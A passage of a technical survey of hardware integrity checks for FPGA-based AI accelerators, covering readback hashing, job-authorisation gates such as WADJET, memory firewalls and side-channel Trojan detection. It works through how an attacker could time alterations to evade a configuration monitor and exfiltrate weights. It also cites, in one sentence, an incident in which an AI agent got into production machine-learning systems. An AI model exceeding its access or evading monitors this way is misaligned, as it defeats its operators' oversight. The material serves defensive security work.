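- the alteration starts at a random time relative to the scan;
- reading a frame is practically instantaneous (it takes about a microsecond);
- the mask doesn't hide the altered bits, and the attacker leaves the monitor alone.

A skilled attacker who knows the order of the readings can alter a frame just after the monitor reads it and restore it before the next reading, with zero chance of detection. Webb's system has the same gap of 16.77 ms.

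Reading the frames in an unpredictable order removes this advantage. The monitor could shuffle the frames before each scan or pick each frame independently, in which case it will read some twice before it reads others once. The table shows the effect for a 75 ms scan and a 15 ms alteration.

| Order of reading | Chance of detection, random start | Chance of detection, best-timed start | Longest wait to detect a permanent alteration |
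|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.20 | 0 | 75 ms |
| Shuffled before each scan | 0.20 | 0.19 | Almost 150 ms |
| Each frame picked independently | 0.18 | 0.18 | No limit, but over 375 ms in only 0.7% of cases |

In the shuffled case, an attacker who can't observe the monitor does best by starting 7.5 ms before the end of one scan, which gives a detection probability of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If they can see which frames the monitor reads, they can wait until it has read their target and then use the rest of that scan without being detected. Independent picks remove this opportunity too, since past reads don't help predict the next one. In practice the monitor would shuffle whole blocks of frames, because it has to hash the frames within a block in a fixed order.

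Random order therefore hardly changes the chance of catching a careless attacker but greatly improves the chance of catching a careful one. It also makes repeated attacks risky, because someone who makes ten separate 15 ms alterations at random times would escape detection only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$).

Still, a single brief alteration would usually succeed, and a circuit that could copy data at 10 GB/s would move 150 MB of weights in 15 ms. Readback is better suited to finding lasting changes. The monitor should also raise an alarm if its scan pauses without explanation, because loading a circuit uses the same port as the scan.

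### Sealing several FPGAs together

In *Securely Sealing Multi-FPGA Systems*, Güneysu, Markov and Weimerskirch describe a similar runtime check for chips that encrypt their bitstreams. The reference values and keys are stored in the encrypted start-up bitstream, so an attacker can't read or change them in the flash memory. On many FPGAs, including the Spartan-6 in their example, internal readback still works after the chip starts from an encrypted bitstream, and it doesn't interrupt the application.

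Güneysu and colleagues estimate that the check needs fewer than 1,000 slices and seven memory blocks, or 8.6% of the slices and 4.1% of the memory blocks on a medium-sized Spartan-6. Most of the slices go to a small processor that runs the check. This looks much smaller than Webb's system, but slices on the two chips differ in size. They reached the estimate by adding up figures for existing components, and they report no scan time or attack test. At the 1.2 Gbit/s they quote for the hash core, hashing a full VU9P configuration would take about half a second.

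Their other proposal is for systems with several FPGAs, where an attacker might replace one chip with another. A trusted party installs secret keys in a secure facility, and the chips then check each other at regular intervals. In one version, a central security module checks each FPGA as follows:

1. The module sends a random number $R_1$.
2. FPGA number $i$ chooses its own random number $R_2$ and replies with $E_{K_i}(R_1, R_2, \mathit{ID}_{\text{module}})$, where $E_{K_i}$ means encryption with that FPGA's key.
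3. The module decrypts the reply, checks $R_1$ and its own identity, and sends back $E_{K_i}(R_1, R_2, \mathit{ID}_i)$.
4. The FPGA checks $R_2$ and its own identity.

The random numbers prevent replay. The identities show each message's intended recipient, so a chip won't accept its own message if an attacker sends it back. In the other two versions, the FPGAs check each other without a central module. The table compares all three for a system of eight FPGAs.

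| Version | Keys | Exchanges per round | What an attacker can do with one FPGA's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central module | One per FPGA, all known to the module | 8 | Replace that FPGA |
| Every pair | One key shared by all | 28 | Replace any FPGA |
| Ring of neighbours | Two per FPGA | 8 | Replace that FPGA |

The sealing circuit needs at most 500 slices. If a check fails, the module might shut the system down, or an FPGA might erase its own configuration.

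A successful exchange proves only that the chip has the right key. If an attacker alters the circuit but leaves the key and the sealing logic intact, the chip will keep answering correctly. The builder should therefore make the chip stop answering as soon as its readback check fails, or derive part of the key from the latest scan, as Webb did.

Güneysu and colleagues assume that the attacker can tap and alter the messages between FPGAs but can't extract keys from a running chip or replace every FPGA at once. They also assume that a trustworthy owner checks the system regularly. An inspector who doesn't trust the owner would therefore need to control the central module or one of the FPGAs.

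### Circuits that repair radiation damage

FPGA vendors already supply monitors that read the configuration continuously, but they designed them to detect bit flips caused by radiation. AMD's monitor, the Soft Error Mitigation controller, uses a CRC and error-correcting codes, which are extra bits in each frame that show which bit has flipped.

*High-Speed Semi-FE Readout Module for ATLAS MDT at HL-LHC* (2026) describes electronics for a particle detector at CERN that use the controller to correct single-bit errors and errors in two adjacent bits. If correction fails, the operators reload the FPGA remotely.

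These repairs are fast. AMD's *Error Correction Latency* (2026) gives a correction time of 44 microseconds, measured from detection, for a correctable error on a single-die UltraScale+ chip. But if only the CRC reveals the error, the controller can't correct it. According to AMD's *Error Detection Report Detect Only*, it also can't locate the error or determine how many bits are wrong.

The controller can also replace a whole frame instead of working out which bits to flip. *Combining Fault Tolerance Techniques and COTS SoC Accelerators for Payload Processing* (2025) uses this mode on a chip for spacecraft and fetches the correct frames from external flash memory. In a system that has to resist attackers, the monitor would need to authenticate those frames first, because anyone who could write to the flash could otherwise use the repair to install their own circuit.

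A circuit can keep malfunctioning after its frames are repaired. *Control and read-out of the HEPD-02 tracking system onboard CSES-02 satellite* (2025) explains that the control logic may be stuck in an invalid state even after the controller has restored the configuration. The satellite's FPGA then sets an error flag, and a separate unit can reset the logic or reload the chip. An accelerator needs a similar reset after a repair, and the operator should discard any results produced since the last clean scan.

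Error-correcting codes cannot replace a hash for detecting deliberate changes. Like a CRC, they are linear, so certain combinations of flipped bits leave the check values valid. In the Hamming(7,4) code, which the satellite uses for its state registers, three well-chosen flips turn one valid word into another. An attacker who writes a complete frame can include the right check bits. Webb rejected the Virtex-4 version of the controller for this reason and because it kept the frame being examined in block memory, where an attacker could change it back before the check.

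An operator can still run such a controller alongside a hash check, because the controller fixes accidental errors quickly. The controller should record every repair, or it might erase the evidence of an attack. Radiation strikes at random, so repeated errors in the same few frames would be suspicious.

AMD's *Systems* advises designers to monitor the controller's health too, because there is a very small chance that it will fail. False alarms are also possible. AMD's *Design Advisory for Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2025) warns that a reference CRC calculated in advance may not match on some of these chips.

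### Comparing the results as well

Neither hash checks nor repairs to the configuration frames cover flip-flop contents. In *Emulated Integrity Replica*, Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026) try to catch errors there by checking what the accelerator computes. Their system, EIR, runs on a Zynq-7000 chip and keeps two software models of the accelerator on the chip's processors. The fast model, Rabbit, computes the expected outputs from the accelerator's inputs, and the slow model, Tortoise, reproduces every register on every clock tick.

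At chosen points, EIR reads back the parts of the fabric that the accelerator uses and saves their state in external memory. Rabbit repeats some of the accelerator's work, and EIR compares the results. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, Tortoise uses the last good state to work out what the registers should now contain, and EIR writes those values into the fabric. EIR finds the registers in the frames with the same kind of location file that Webb used to find the flip-flops he wanted to ignore.

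| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Save the state | 31.46 ms |
| Check it | 39.3 ms |
| Work out the correct state | 31.91 ms |
| Write it back | 5.7 ms |

The four steps together take about 108 ms. Malik and colleagues describe the downtime as only a few milliseconds, but that is true only of the last step. The accelerator computes one dense layer of a neural network in 43.54 microseconds, and pausing to save the state after every such layer would make it run about 700 times slower, so the saves have to be infrequent.

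Rabbit is also slower than the accelerator. While the fabric computes a dense layer with 4,096 multiplications, the processor can repeat only about 311 of them. Malik and colleagues therefore check the multiplications with the largest results, since errors there are the most likely to change the network's answer. In their tests on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, checking the top 30% in each dense layer covered every error that caused a misclassification. They caution that this percentage may not apply to other networks.

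EIR has the advantage of adding no second accelerator to the fabric. Across eleven test circuits, running two copies and comparing them took 2 to 2.25 times the area and raised the average power from 2.98 W to 5.79 W.

Malik and colleagues introduced their test errors into the saved copy of the state, not into the running fabric. They argue that a real fault would show up in the saved copy too. This is plausible for a fault that lasts until the next save, but they haven't demonstrated it. EIR also leaves block memories to their built-in error correction and doesn't cover permanent faults.

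As a security check, EIR misses different changes than a hash does. It could detect a corrupted register that the mask hides, if the error affects an output it checks. But it would miss an altered circuit that copies the weights elsewhere and still computes the right results. A hash would detect that circuit if it stayed in place for a full scan. An attacker who knew which multiplications EIR checks could also tamper with the others.

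EIR's recovery step would not remove an altered circuit either, because it writes back only the bits that hold the accelerator's state and leaves the other lookup-table and routing settings alone. If an attacker had changed one of those settings, the accelerator would resume from a correct state with the altered circuit still in place, so the operator would also have to reload the affected frames from an authenticated copy.

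## Authorising each job on an approved accelerator

Digest checks can't stop the host from starting an unapproved job on an approved circuit. Each register write crosses the bus separately, and the circuit runs with whatever values are in the registers when the start bit arrives. The accelerator can't check whether the writes belong to the same job, whether anyone approved that job, or whether the job has already run.

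A single wrong write can do harm. A changed output address sends the result to another customer's buffer, and a changed size makes the accelerator read or write past the end of the intended data. The host could also resend an old job unchanged. Whether the cause is a driver bug or an attacker, the software is allowed to use the accelerator, so checking its identity doesn't help. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent got into production machine-learning systems as evidence that software with valid credentials can misbehave.

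WADJET is a gate in the fabric, between the processor and the accelerator's registers. A separate authority approves each job, and the gate releases a job only if it is complete and unused.

### Sealing and releasing a job

El-Hadedy's system runs on a Zynq-7020, a small chip that combines Arm processors with an FPGA fabric. The accelerator does one matrix multiplication per job, which takes 12 register writes:

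| Writes | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Address of the input |
| 3–4 | Address of the weights |
| 5–6 | Address of the output |
| 7–9 | Matrix sizes |
| 10–11 | Control settings |
| 12 | Start bit |

Each write consists of a 32-bit register address and a 32-bit value, so the whole job $J$ is 96 bytes. The authority runs on another board and shares a secret key $K$ with the gate. It seals the job with Ascon-AEAD128, a lightweight standard cipher that encrypts data and computes a tag in one operation:

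$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Seal}_K(e \,\|\, s,\; s,\; J)$$

Here $C$ is the encrypted job, $T$ is a 128-bit tag, $s$ is the job's sequence number and $e$ is a session number. The first argument is the cipher's nonce, and the second is data that the tag covers but the cipher doesn't encrypt. The host software never has $K$, so it can deliver or withhold a sealed job but can't change it without invalidating the tag. The release works as follows:

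1. The host copies the sealed job into the gate's staging buffer and asks the gate to start.
2. The gate decrypts the job into a separate quarantine buffer and checks the tag.
3. It compares $s$ with the highest sequence number it has accepted so far, and rejects the job unless $s$ is higher.
4. It records $s$ as the new highest number, which uses up the approval.
5. It sends the 12 writes to the accelerator one at a time, with the start bit last.

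The quarantine buffer is necessary because the cipher produces decrypted data before it has finished checking the tag. Without the buffer, a forged job could already be in the registers when the check failed. Step 4 comes before step 5 so that the host can't resend a job that a bus error has interrupted. If the error occurs before the start bit is set, the accelerator is left configured but idle, and the authority has to issue a new job.

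Sequence numbers don't have to be consecutive. If the host submits job 8 before job 7, job 8 runs and job 7 never can. The host can therefore block approved work but can't repeat or reorder it. The host can also delay a job, because sealed jobs have no expiry time. It could keep job 8 for an hour and then run it, as long as it had submitted nothing newer and the key hadn't changed. To control when a job runs, the authority would need to add a time limit, and the gate would need a trustworthy clock.

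The gate must also be the only route to the accelerator. In El-Hadedy's design, the processor can reach the gate's 4 KB block of registers and nothing else in the fabric. The accelerator's registers have addresses only on the gate's own bus port. A bypass would require different wiring, which would change the configuration's digest.

In this system, the authority builds every job itself instead of just signing what the host proposes. It uses matrix sizes that it holds and the addresses of three data buffers, which the board registers during setup.

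### Why checking each write separately fails

A simpler gate that checked a tag on each write and passed valid writes on immediately would let the host mix writes from different approved jobs. Suppose the authority has approved job A for one customer and job B for another, and the host sends the first four writes of A and the last eight of B. All twelve tags are valid, but the accelerator multiplies A's input by A's weights and puts the result in B's output buffer.

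El-Hadedy tried this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs with random addresses and sizes. Each pair has 11 places to switch from one job to the other, which makes 11,000 mixed jobs.

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Valid tag on each write | 8,000 unapproved configurations started |
| Valid tag and a counter that must increase | 8,000 unapproved configurations started |
| Valid tag and a counter that must be consecutive | None started, but the first job's writes were already in the registers |
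| Whole job verified first | No writes released |

The other 3,000 mixtures were harmless because they switched to the second job after the ninth, tenth or eleventh write. Only control settings and the start bit came from the second job, and those are the same in every job. A counter that only has to increase doesn't help, because all the second job's numbers are higher than the first's.

ShEF authenticates each register message but does not describe a counter for these messages. Salus, a similar system for a combined processor and FPGA, adds a session counter but still forwards each write as it arrives. El-Hadedy modelled these rules from the published descriptions and did not attack either system. The danger is also smaller on El-Hadedy's own board, where every approved job uses the same three addresses, so a mixture of jobs could only get the sizes wrong.

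### Tests with a language model

The hardware test used SmolLM2, a small language model with 30 layers. Each layer needs seven matrix multiplications, so one pass through the model takes 210 jobs. El-Hadedy ran 100 passes, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs.

The gate released none of 14,700 altered or repeated jobs. Seven kinds of attack were each tried ten times at each of the 210 positions. Six kinds changed the tag, one of the three addresses, the sizes or the control settings, and the tag check rejected all 12,600 of these attempts. The seventh resent a job that had already run. Its tag was still valid, but the sequence check rejected all 2,100 attempts. After every rejection, the gate accepted a fresh approved job without a restart. It also rejected a job saved from before a restart, because the new session had a new key.

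The processor can't read the accelerator's registers, so El-Hadedy took these verdicts from the gate's own status register. Some evidence comes from outside the gate. The accelerator's output matched a software calculation for all 1,980 approved jobs that El-Hadedy compared. In a further 5,880 rejected attempts, the weights and logs of a training program that used the accelerator's results did not change.

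The attack count is weak evidence of how hard a job is to forge. A random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, so 12,600 failures are expected if the logic around the cipher works. The tests are a useful check of that logic, but they did not cover shortened or reordered jobs, bus errors, or writes that arrive while the gate is busy.

#### Cost

The gate uses 3,965 lookup tables, or 7.45% of those on the Zynq-7020. It uses no memory blocks, since the accelerator already takes all of the chip's. The same number of lookup tables would be about 0.3% of those on the VU9P.

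With a compiled driver, a direct start takes about 3 µs and a sealed one about 13 µs. Most of the extra time goes on copying the sealed job into the gate, because the processor now makes 51 register writes instead of 12. The gate's own work takes under 4 µs. The added 10 µs or so doesn't depend on the size of the matrices. The two types of job in the test had median run times of 0.72 ms and 2.09 ms, so simple arithmetic gives

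$$\frac{0.010}{0.72} \approx 1.4\%, \qquad \frac{0.010}{2.09} \approx 0.5\%$$

These figures depend on the compiled driver. The test campaign ran in Python, where 51 writes took 0.89 ms and 12 writes took 0.23 ms. The extra 0.66 ms nearly doubles the time for the shorter job.

The figures also exclude the time the authority needs to seal and deliver a job, which El-Hadedy didn't measure. If the host had to request each job over a network with a 0.2 ms round trip, this would add 42 ms to every pass through the model. The authority could seal all 210 jobs in advance, but the host would then hold a stock of unused approvals.

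### What the proof covers and what it assumes

El-Hadedy used an automated solver to prove 33 properties of the gate's release logic, with another 72 checks on individual words in its buffers. The most important are:

- The gate writes to the accelerator only after the cipher core has reported a valid tag and the sequence number has passed its check.
- The gate has already recorded the number when the first write goes out, so it never releases a job twice.
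- The host can't change the key or the staged job while the gate is working on it.
- The gate sends the decrypted writes in order and stops at the first bus error.

The proof covers any sequence of bus inputs, including cases the hardware tests left out. It also covers any register addresses and up to 32 writes per job, so it applies to other accelerators with the same kind of interface. To check that the properties weren't too weak, El-Hadedy planted 12 faults, such as a missing sequence comparison, in the design one at a time, and the proof failed each time.

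The proof treats the cipher core as a black box, so the evidence that the core decrypts correctly comes from standard test vectors and the experiments. The proof applies to the gate's source code, so it wouldn't reveal a fault that the design tools added when generating the bitstream. It also assumes that the only reset happens at the start.

The most serious assumption is about resets. A reset clears the gate's key, the lock that prevents anyone from changing the key, and the highest accepted sequence number. On a Zynq-7000 chip, software on the processor can reset the fabric, change its clock or load another configuration. An attacker with those controls could reset the gate, install their own key and seal any job they liked. If the boot software reloaded the old key after a reset, the gate would accept every old job again. El-Hadedy therefore requires a fresh key after each reset and says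 a product must keep the reset, clock and configuration controls in the processor's secure world, a protected mode that the ordinary operating system can't enter. The prototype doesn't include that restriction.

Readback needs the same protection. The gate has no memory blocks, so its key is presumably in flip-flops, which EIR reads back on the same family of chips. The key register is write-only on the bus, but that wouldn't stop someone who could read the frames. A hash check on the configuration masks flip-flops, so it wouldn't detect a fault that lowered the highest accepted number.

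In the prototype, a program on the board receives the key from the authority, loads it into the gate and reports having locked it. An owner who controlled that program could keep a copy of the key. An inspector who doubts the owner would therefore need attestation of the boot software as well as the circuit. Even then, WADJET's threat model would not cover physical attacks.

### Checks in other places

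#### At the accelerator's memory port

*AKER* (Restuccia, Meza and Kastner, 2021) checks the accelerator's memory requests instead of the host's commands. A wrapper around each accelerator holds one list of address ranges for reading and another for writing. It passes on a request only if it fits entirely inside one range. After an illegal request, the wrapper cuts the accelerator off, saves the details and alerts a trusted controller, which can reset or reload the circuit before readmitting it. The check adds one clock cycle per request and uses 263 to 730 lookup tables for 2 to 16 ranges.

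Blocking bad requests at their source also protects the other accelerators. In one test, Restuccia and colleagues made one accelerator flood the bus with illegal requests while another read 16 words from memory. The read took 1.22 µs with AKER and 38.72 µs with AMD's built-in protection unit, which rejects requests only when they reach the memory side.

An AKER wrapper would work well as the address check on a region's memory port. But it has no record of past jobs, so it can't check whether a series of permitted requests makes up an approved job. The wrapper would complement WADJET because it could still block an access if the authority sealed a wrong address by mistake. It could also restrain a circuit that misuses a legitimate command. In *Network-on-Chip Firewall*, LeMay and Gunter (2018) built a malicious graphics circuit that let any app able to display an image install a keylogger.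 They blocked it with an earlier firewall of this type.

The evidence for AKER's correctness, unlike WADJET's, comes from simulation. Restuccia and colleagues generated 1,830 security properties across three levels of the design, but checked them only in the situations that the simulation reached.

#### In trusted software

*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang et al., 2022) protects GPU tasks on Arm devices with a small monitor in TrustZone, Arm's older system for separating secure software from the ordinary operating system. The untrusted driver still prepares each task. The monitor then locks the GPU's registers, makes sure that no hidden task is running, checks the task's code, data and page tables, and submits the task itself. It needs 1,366 lines of trusted code, compared with about 30,000 lines in the GPU driver. The overhead was 4.70–15.26%.

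CAGE applies a similar idea to Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Wang, Lu and colleagues extended it from GPUs to FPGAs in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*. The untrusted driver prepares a dummy task without the confidential data. The monitor checks the user's signature on the task description, substitutes the real data buffers and writes the start command. For an FPGA, the description also specifies which buffer belongs to which data channel in the circuit, because swapping two buffers could send confidential data to the wrong place. The overhead on their benchmarks was 9.61–16.30%.

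Both monitors make sure that the accelerator is idle before they start a task, but WADJET accepts a new job as soon as it has sent the last write of the previous one. A hostile host could therefore submit a second approved job while the first was still running. This could mix the two jobs' addresses, depending on when the circuit reads its registers. El-Hadedy's tests always waited for the first job to finish, and a gate that waits automatically is future work.

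The drawback of a monitor is that every task depends on its software. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), attacks on TrustZone also apply to designs like StrongBox. WADJET also needs the secure world, but only to protect a key and three controls.

#### Inside the accelerator

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) puts the check in the GPU itself. According to El-Hadedy, a modified command processor verifies groups of encrypted commands and uses a counter to reject any that someone has dropped, repeated or reordered. This is the closest design to WADJET, but only a GPU manufacturer could build it. Volos and colleagues emulated the new hardware on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and measured an overhead of 17–33%, mostly from encrypting data sent to and from the GPU.

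| System | Where the check runs | Verifies the whole job first | Rejects a repeated job | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKER | FPGA logic | No | No | One clock cycle per memory request |
| StrongBox | Monitor in TrustZone | Yes | Not described | 4.70–15.26% |
| CAGE | Monitor in Arm CCA | Yes | Suggested but not built | 9.61–16.30% |
| Graviton | Modified GPU | Yes | Yes | 17–33% |
| WADJET | FPGA logic | Yes | Yes | About 10 µs per job |

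The percentages include work that WADJET doesn't do, such as protecting the data, so they aren't a fair comparison of speed.

### Approved weights and inputs

WADJET fixes which buffers the accelerator reads but not their contents. The host places the weights and inputs in the approved buffers, so it could replace an approved model with another whose matrices are the same sizes, and every job would still have a valid tag.

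*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the choice of model. The device's provider embeds a device-specific fingerprint in each approved neural network, and the device treats a matching fingerprint as proof that the network is authorised. The system is meant to protect device makers' intellectual property and prevent unregulated use of their hardware. A fingerprint can show that the provider released a model for a particular device, but it doesn't cover the inputs. It may also survive small changes to the weights, whereas a digest would reveal any change.

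Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, cover both weights and inputs. Their accelerator hashes each as it arrives, and also keeps a running hash of the instructions it executes and their arguments. At the end it signs everything together with the output:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{input}),\; H(\text{weights}),\; H(\text{output}),\; H(\text{instructions})\big)$$

The user can then check that the result came from the right model, input and sequence of operations. However, this check happens after the run, so it can't stop an unapproved job from starting. GuardNN limits what such a job can leak by having no instruction that outputs private data unencrypted.

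Hashing the weights once isn't enough if the host can change them afterwards. On a Zynq, the processor and the accelerator share external memory. To detect such changes, GuardNN stores a MAC for each chunk of data (512 bytes, for example) and checks it whenever the accelerator reads the chunk.

Hua and colleagues built only the confidentiality part on an FPGA, where it slowed four image classifiers by at most 3.1%. They simulated the integrity checks, and the two protections together added about 5% to the run time of one classifier, VGG. They also give the average overhead for inference as 1.05%, which looks like a mistake for 1.05 times the original run time. Signing an output took 4.8 ms on the FPGA's small built-in processor. That delay is acceptable once per result, but signing after each of SmolLM2's 210 matrix multiplications would take about a second per pass.

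A builder could combine the two approaches by adding the digests of the approved weights and input to WADJET's sealed job, though nobody seems to have done so yet. The gate would then start the accelerator only after a hash circuit had confirmed both, and per-chunk MACs would catch later changes. The SHA-256 core described earlier runs at 197 MB/s, so it would take about 0.7 seconds to hash 135 MB of weights. It would therefore make sense to hash them once, when the model is loaded, rather than before every job.

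## Using power, timing and memory traffic to detect hidden activity

A circuit can match its digest and run only authorised jobs, yet still contain hidden logic that reviewers missed. When that logic activates, it switches transistors, which disturbs the supply voltage, and it may also use extra clock cycles or move extra data. A side-channel guard can look for these effects while the accelerator runs. Cycle and transfer counts can be exact, so even a small discrepancy is suspicious. Voltage readings are noisy, so a small disturbance is hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

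### How a busy circuit slows its neighbours

Switching a wire takes energy because the supply has to charge the wire's capacitance. A circuit with capacitance $C$, voltage $V$ and switching frequency $f$ draws power

$$P = CV^2f$$

The current arrives through wiring that all regions share. If that wiring has resistance $R$ and inductance $L$, a current $I$ lowers the voltage from $V_0$ to

$$V = V_0 - IR - L\frac{dI}{dt}$$

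The last term depends on how fast the current changes, so a sudden start causes a deep, brief dip followed by a shallower, lasting one. Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier (2021), in *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, switched on 30,000 small oscillating circuits at once in an Intel Stratix 10. The circuits used only 1.6% of the chip's lookup tables, but the voltage at their centre fell from 900 mV to 800 mV before settling at 863 mV.

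Transistors supply less current at a lower voltage, so wires take longer to charge and signals travel more slowly. A sensor in the fabric can therefore detect a voltage drop by timing its own signal.

One such sensor is the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters (gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0). The signal never settles. With $n$ inverters that each take time $t_d$, the frequency is

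$$f = \frac{1}{2nt_d}$$

because the signal has to go round twice to return to its starting value. Five inverters with a delay of 0.2 ns each oscillate at 500 MHz, so a counter reaches 2,500 in 5 µs. If a voltage drop lengthens every delay by 4%, the count falls to 2,404. But a drop that lasts only 10 ns would lower the count by about 0.2, which the sensor can't register.

A time-to-digital converter (TDC) takes a reading on every clock tick. A signal travels along a chain of very fast gates, and at the next tick a row of flip-flops records how far it has gone. In *Voltage Sensor Implementations for Remote Power Attacks on FPGAs*, Moini, Deric and colleagues used a chain of 256 steps, each about 25 picoseconds long on an Artix-7 chip. They tuned a delay in front of the chain so that the signal normally reached about step 128. With a 10 ns clock, a 4% slowdown would stop the signal about 15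 steps earlier, so the TDC could register the same brief drop that a ring oscillator misses. A ring oscillator needs no tuning, but the designer of a TDC has to place the chain carefully and tune the delay, or the reading may stick at 0 or 256.

To compare the sensors, Moini and colleagues made 7,000 flip-flops switch at once on the Artix-7 board, which has none of the capacitors that normally smooth the supply voltage. The average of three TDC runs had a 99% correlation with a reference trace, while the ring oscillator hadn't reached that level after 1,000 runs. On two ordinary boards, with Zynq-7000 and UltraScale+ chips, the TDC detected a small voltage drop when 10,000 flip-flops switched, but the ring oscillator detected no drop even after 500 runs.

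AMD's chips also have a built-in voltage monitor. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* reports that the monitor takes only 200,000 readings a second on a Virtex UltraScale+, or one every 5 µs, and can't capture changes inside the fabric.

### Following one detector from sensor to alarm

Provelengios and colleagues built a monitor for a Stratix 10 shared by four tenants. It is designed to catch a circuit that tries to crash the board by drawing too much power. It works as follows:

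1. Each tenant's region contains nine ring oscillators, spaced so that a boundary between two regions is equally far from the sensors on either side.
2. Before monitoring starts, a processor on the chip collects 10,000 readings from each sensor over 50 ms, with no attack running. From these it computes a normal total $N_i$ for each region $i$.
3. During operation, the processor adds up the region's nine counts every 5 µs to get $x_i$, and computes the ratio $y_i = x_i / N_i$.
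4. If $y_i \le 0.93$, the processor treats the region as the source of an attack and stops its clock.

The detector thus uses a single feature, the ratio $y_i$. To choose the threshold, Provelengios and colleagues built a power-wasting circuit from a chain of AES encryption rounds and lengthened the chain until it crashed the board. The circuit caused a crash in fewer than 1% of trials with 91 rounds and in every trial with 95 or more. Sensor counts in the attacker's region then fell to 92–93% of normal, so they set the threshold at 93%.

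In the test, the monitor stopped the attacker's clock within 21 µs, before the board reset. That might be too slow on another board, since the fastest attack that Nassar and colleagues tested crashed their board in 12 µs.

The 36 sensors take up less than 0.1% of the chip's logic, but the circuitry that connects the processor to memory and the rest of the fabric takes another 2%. Using more sensors locates the attacking circuit more precisely. In a trial with 218 sensors across the chip, location estimates from ten randomly chosen sensors fell outside the attacking circuit, and estimates began to fall inside it when 50 or more were used. The finished monitor needs fewer sensors because it only has to tell four regions apart.

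Loading a partial bitstream normally overwrites every logic cell in a reconfigurable region, including any sensors there. The builder therefore has to include the sensors in each approved circuit or place them just outside the region. *Nonintrusive and Adaptive Monitoring for Locating Voltage Attacks in Virtualized FPGAs* presents another option, in which trusted software places the tenants' circuits first and then fits sensors around them. On a Virtex-7, this method located the attacker in every experiment.

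The 93% threshold suits circuits that draw modest power. An ordinary ten-round AES circuit lowered the voltage by only 10 mV, compared with 73 mV for the 95-round attack. A matrix multiplier that fills half the chip and starts all at once might cause a much larger dip than the AES circuit, so its owner would have to measure normal jobs before choosing a threshold.

### Hidden logic that draws little power

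A Trojan that leaks weights has no need to crash the board. Suppose its hidden logic draws only 1 mW. The oscillators on the Stratix 10 drew about 2.3 mW each, and 30,000 of them lowered the voltage by 100 mV. In proportion, 1 mW would lower it by about 1.4 microvolts, around 50,000 times less than the drop that set the 93% threshold. (The drop also depends on how densely the logic is packed, so this only gives the scale.)

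Averaging can reveal small effects. If a single reading has random noise $\sigma$, the average of $N$ readings has noise $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose hidden logic shifts a TDC reading by 0.01 steps and the noise is one step. For the shift to be five times the remaining noise, the monitor needs

$$N = \left(\frac{5 \times 1}{0.01}\right)^2 = 250{,}000$$

readings, which take 2.5 ms at 100 MHz. But averaging removes only random noise. If the accelerator is processing different data from before, its own power changes too, probably by far more than 0.01 steps. Logic that is active for just a few microseconds will also have finished long before the average is ready.

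A detection rate can be misleading without a false-positive rate, as older attempts to detect Trojans with ring oscillators show. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) describes a network of oscillators that detected 80–90% of Trojans on average. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques for Trojan Detection with Ring Oscillator Network* (2019) gives a false-positive rate of nearly 50% for an earlier network with a simple classifier. A detector with both of those rates would flag almost half of all clean chips, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a Trojan.

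*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) reports that magnetic sensors built into a custom 65 nm chip detected and located active Trojans in an AES circuit within 10 ms, without a clean chip for comparison. An older design with one coil over the whole chip missed small Trojans and needed more than 10,000 measurements to find larger ones. An FPGA's owner can't add such sensors because they are part of the silicon.

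*A Scalable and Power-Aware Security Health Monitor for FPGAs Using Lightweight Sensors* (2025), a preprint without peer review, proposes combining several kinds of reading. Small agents across the chip would watch features such as oscillator frequency, average power and configuration errors, and report anything unusual to a central manager. The manager would use a one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal readings only. For a new set of readings $x$, it computes

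$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x) - \rho$$

where the $x_i$ are stored examples of normal behaviour, $K$ measures how similar two sets of readings are, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the cut-off $\rho$. A negative score raises an alarm. The proposal's example stores eight sets of ten features, which is small enough to evaluate within microseconds.

Training needs no examples of Trojans, which helps because nobody can collect every kind in advance. But the method flags anything unfamiliar, including a harmless new neural network. The proposal includes no measurements of its own, and the detection rates it quotes, such as over 90% for the TrustGuard monitor, come from other systems. Its estimate of about 50 lookup tables per agent also looks optimistic, since one of the Stratix 10 sensors uses 20 logic modules, which can hold up to 40 lookup tables, without any detection logic.

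### Checking states and clock ticks

A correct digital circuit takes the same steps every time, so a monitor can compare its control signals with a prediction. For example, if the inputs are already on the chip, a 16 by 16 grid of multipliers takes $K + 30$ ticks to multiply a 16 by $K$ matrix by a $K$ by 16 matrix. The last unit in the grid receives its first numbers 30 ticks after the first unit does. With $K = 1{,}024$, the job should take 1,054 ticks, so if it takes 1,060, the control logic has done something else.

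Paul, Guha and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Trojan-Resilient NTT*, built a monitor of this type on an Artix-7. It protects a number-theoretic transform (NTT), which speeds up polynomial multiplication in post-quantum cryptography. The transform sends data through a fixed sequence of arithmetic, as a matrix multiplier does, though it isn't an AI workload. It has five stages, each starting one clock cycle after the previous one, and takes 1,028 cycles in total.

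A four-bit register controls the NTT's stages by passing a 1 from bit to bit. The monitor has its own copy of this register, separate from the NTT's logic, and compares the two every clock cycle. If a Trojan suppresses the signal to write a result, for instance, that signal no longer matches the copy. A counter also checks that the main control signals stay on for the right number of cycles.

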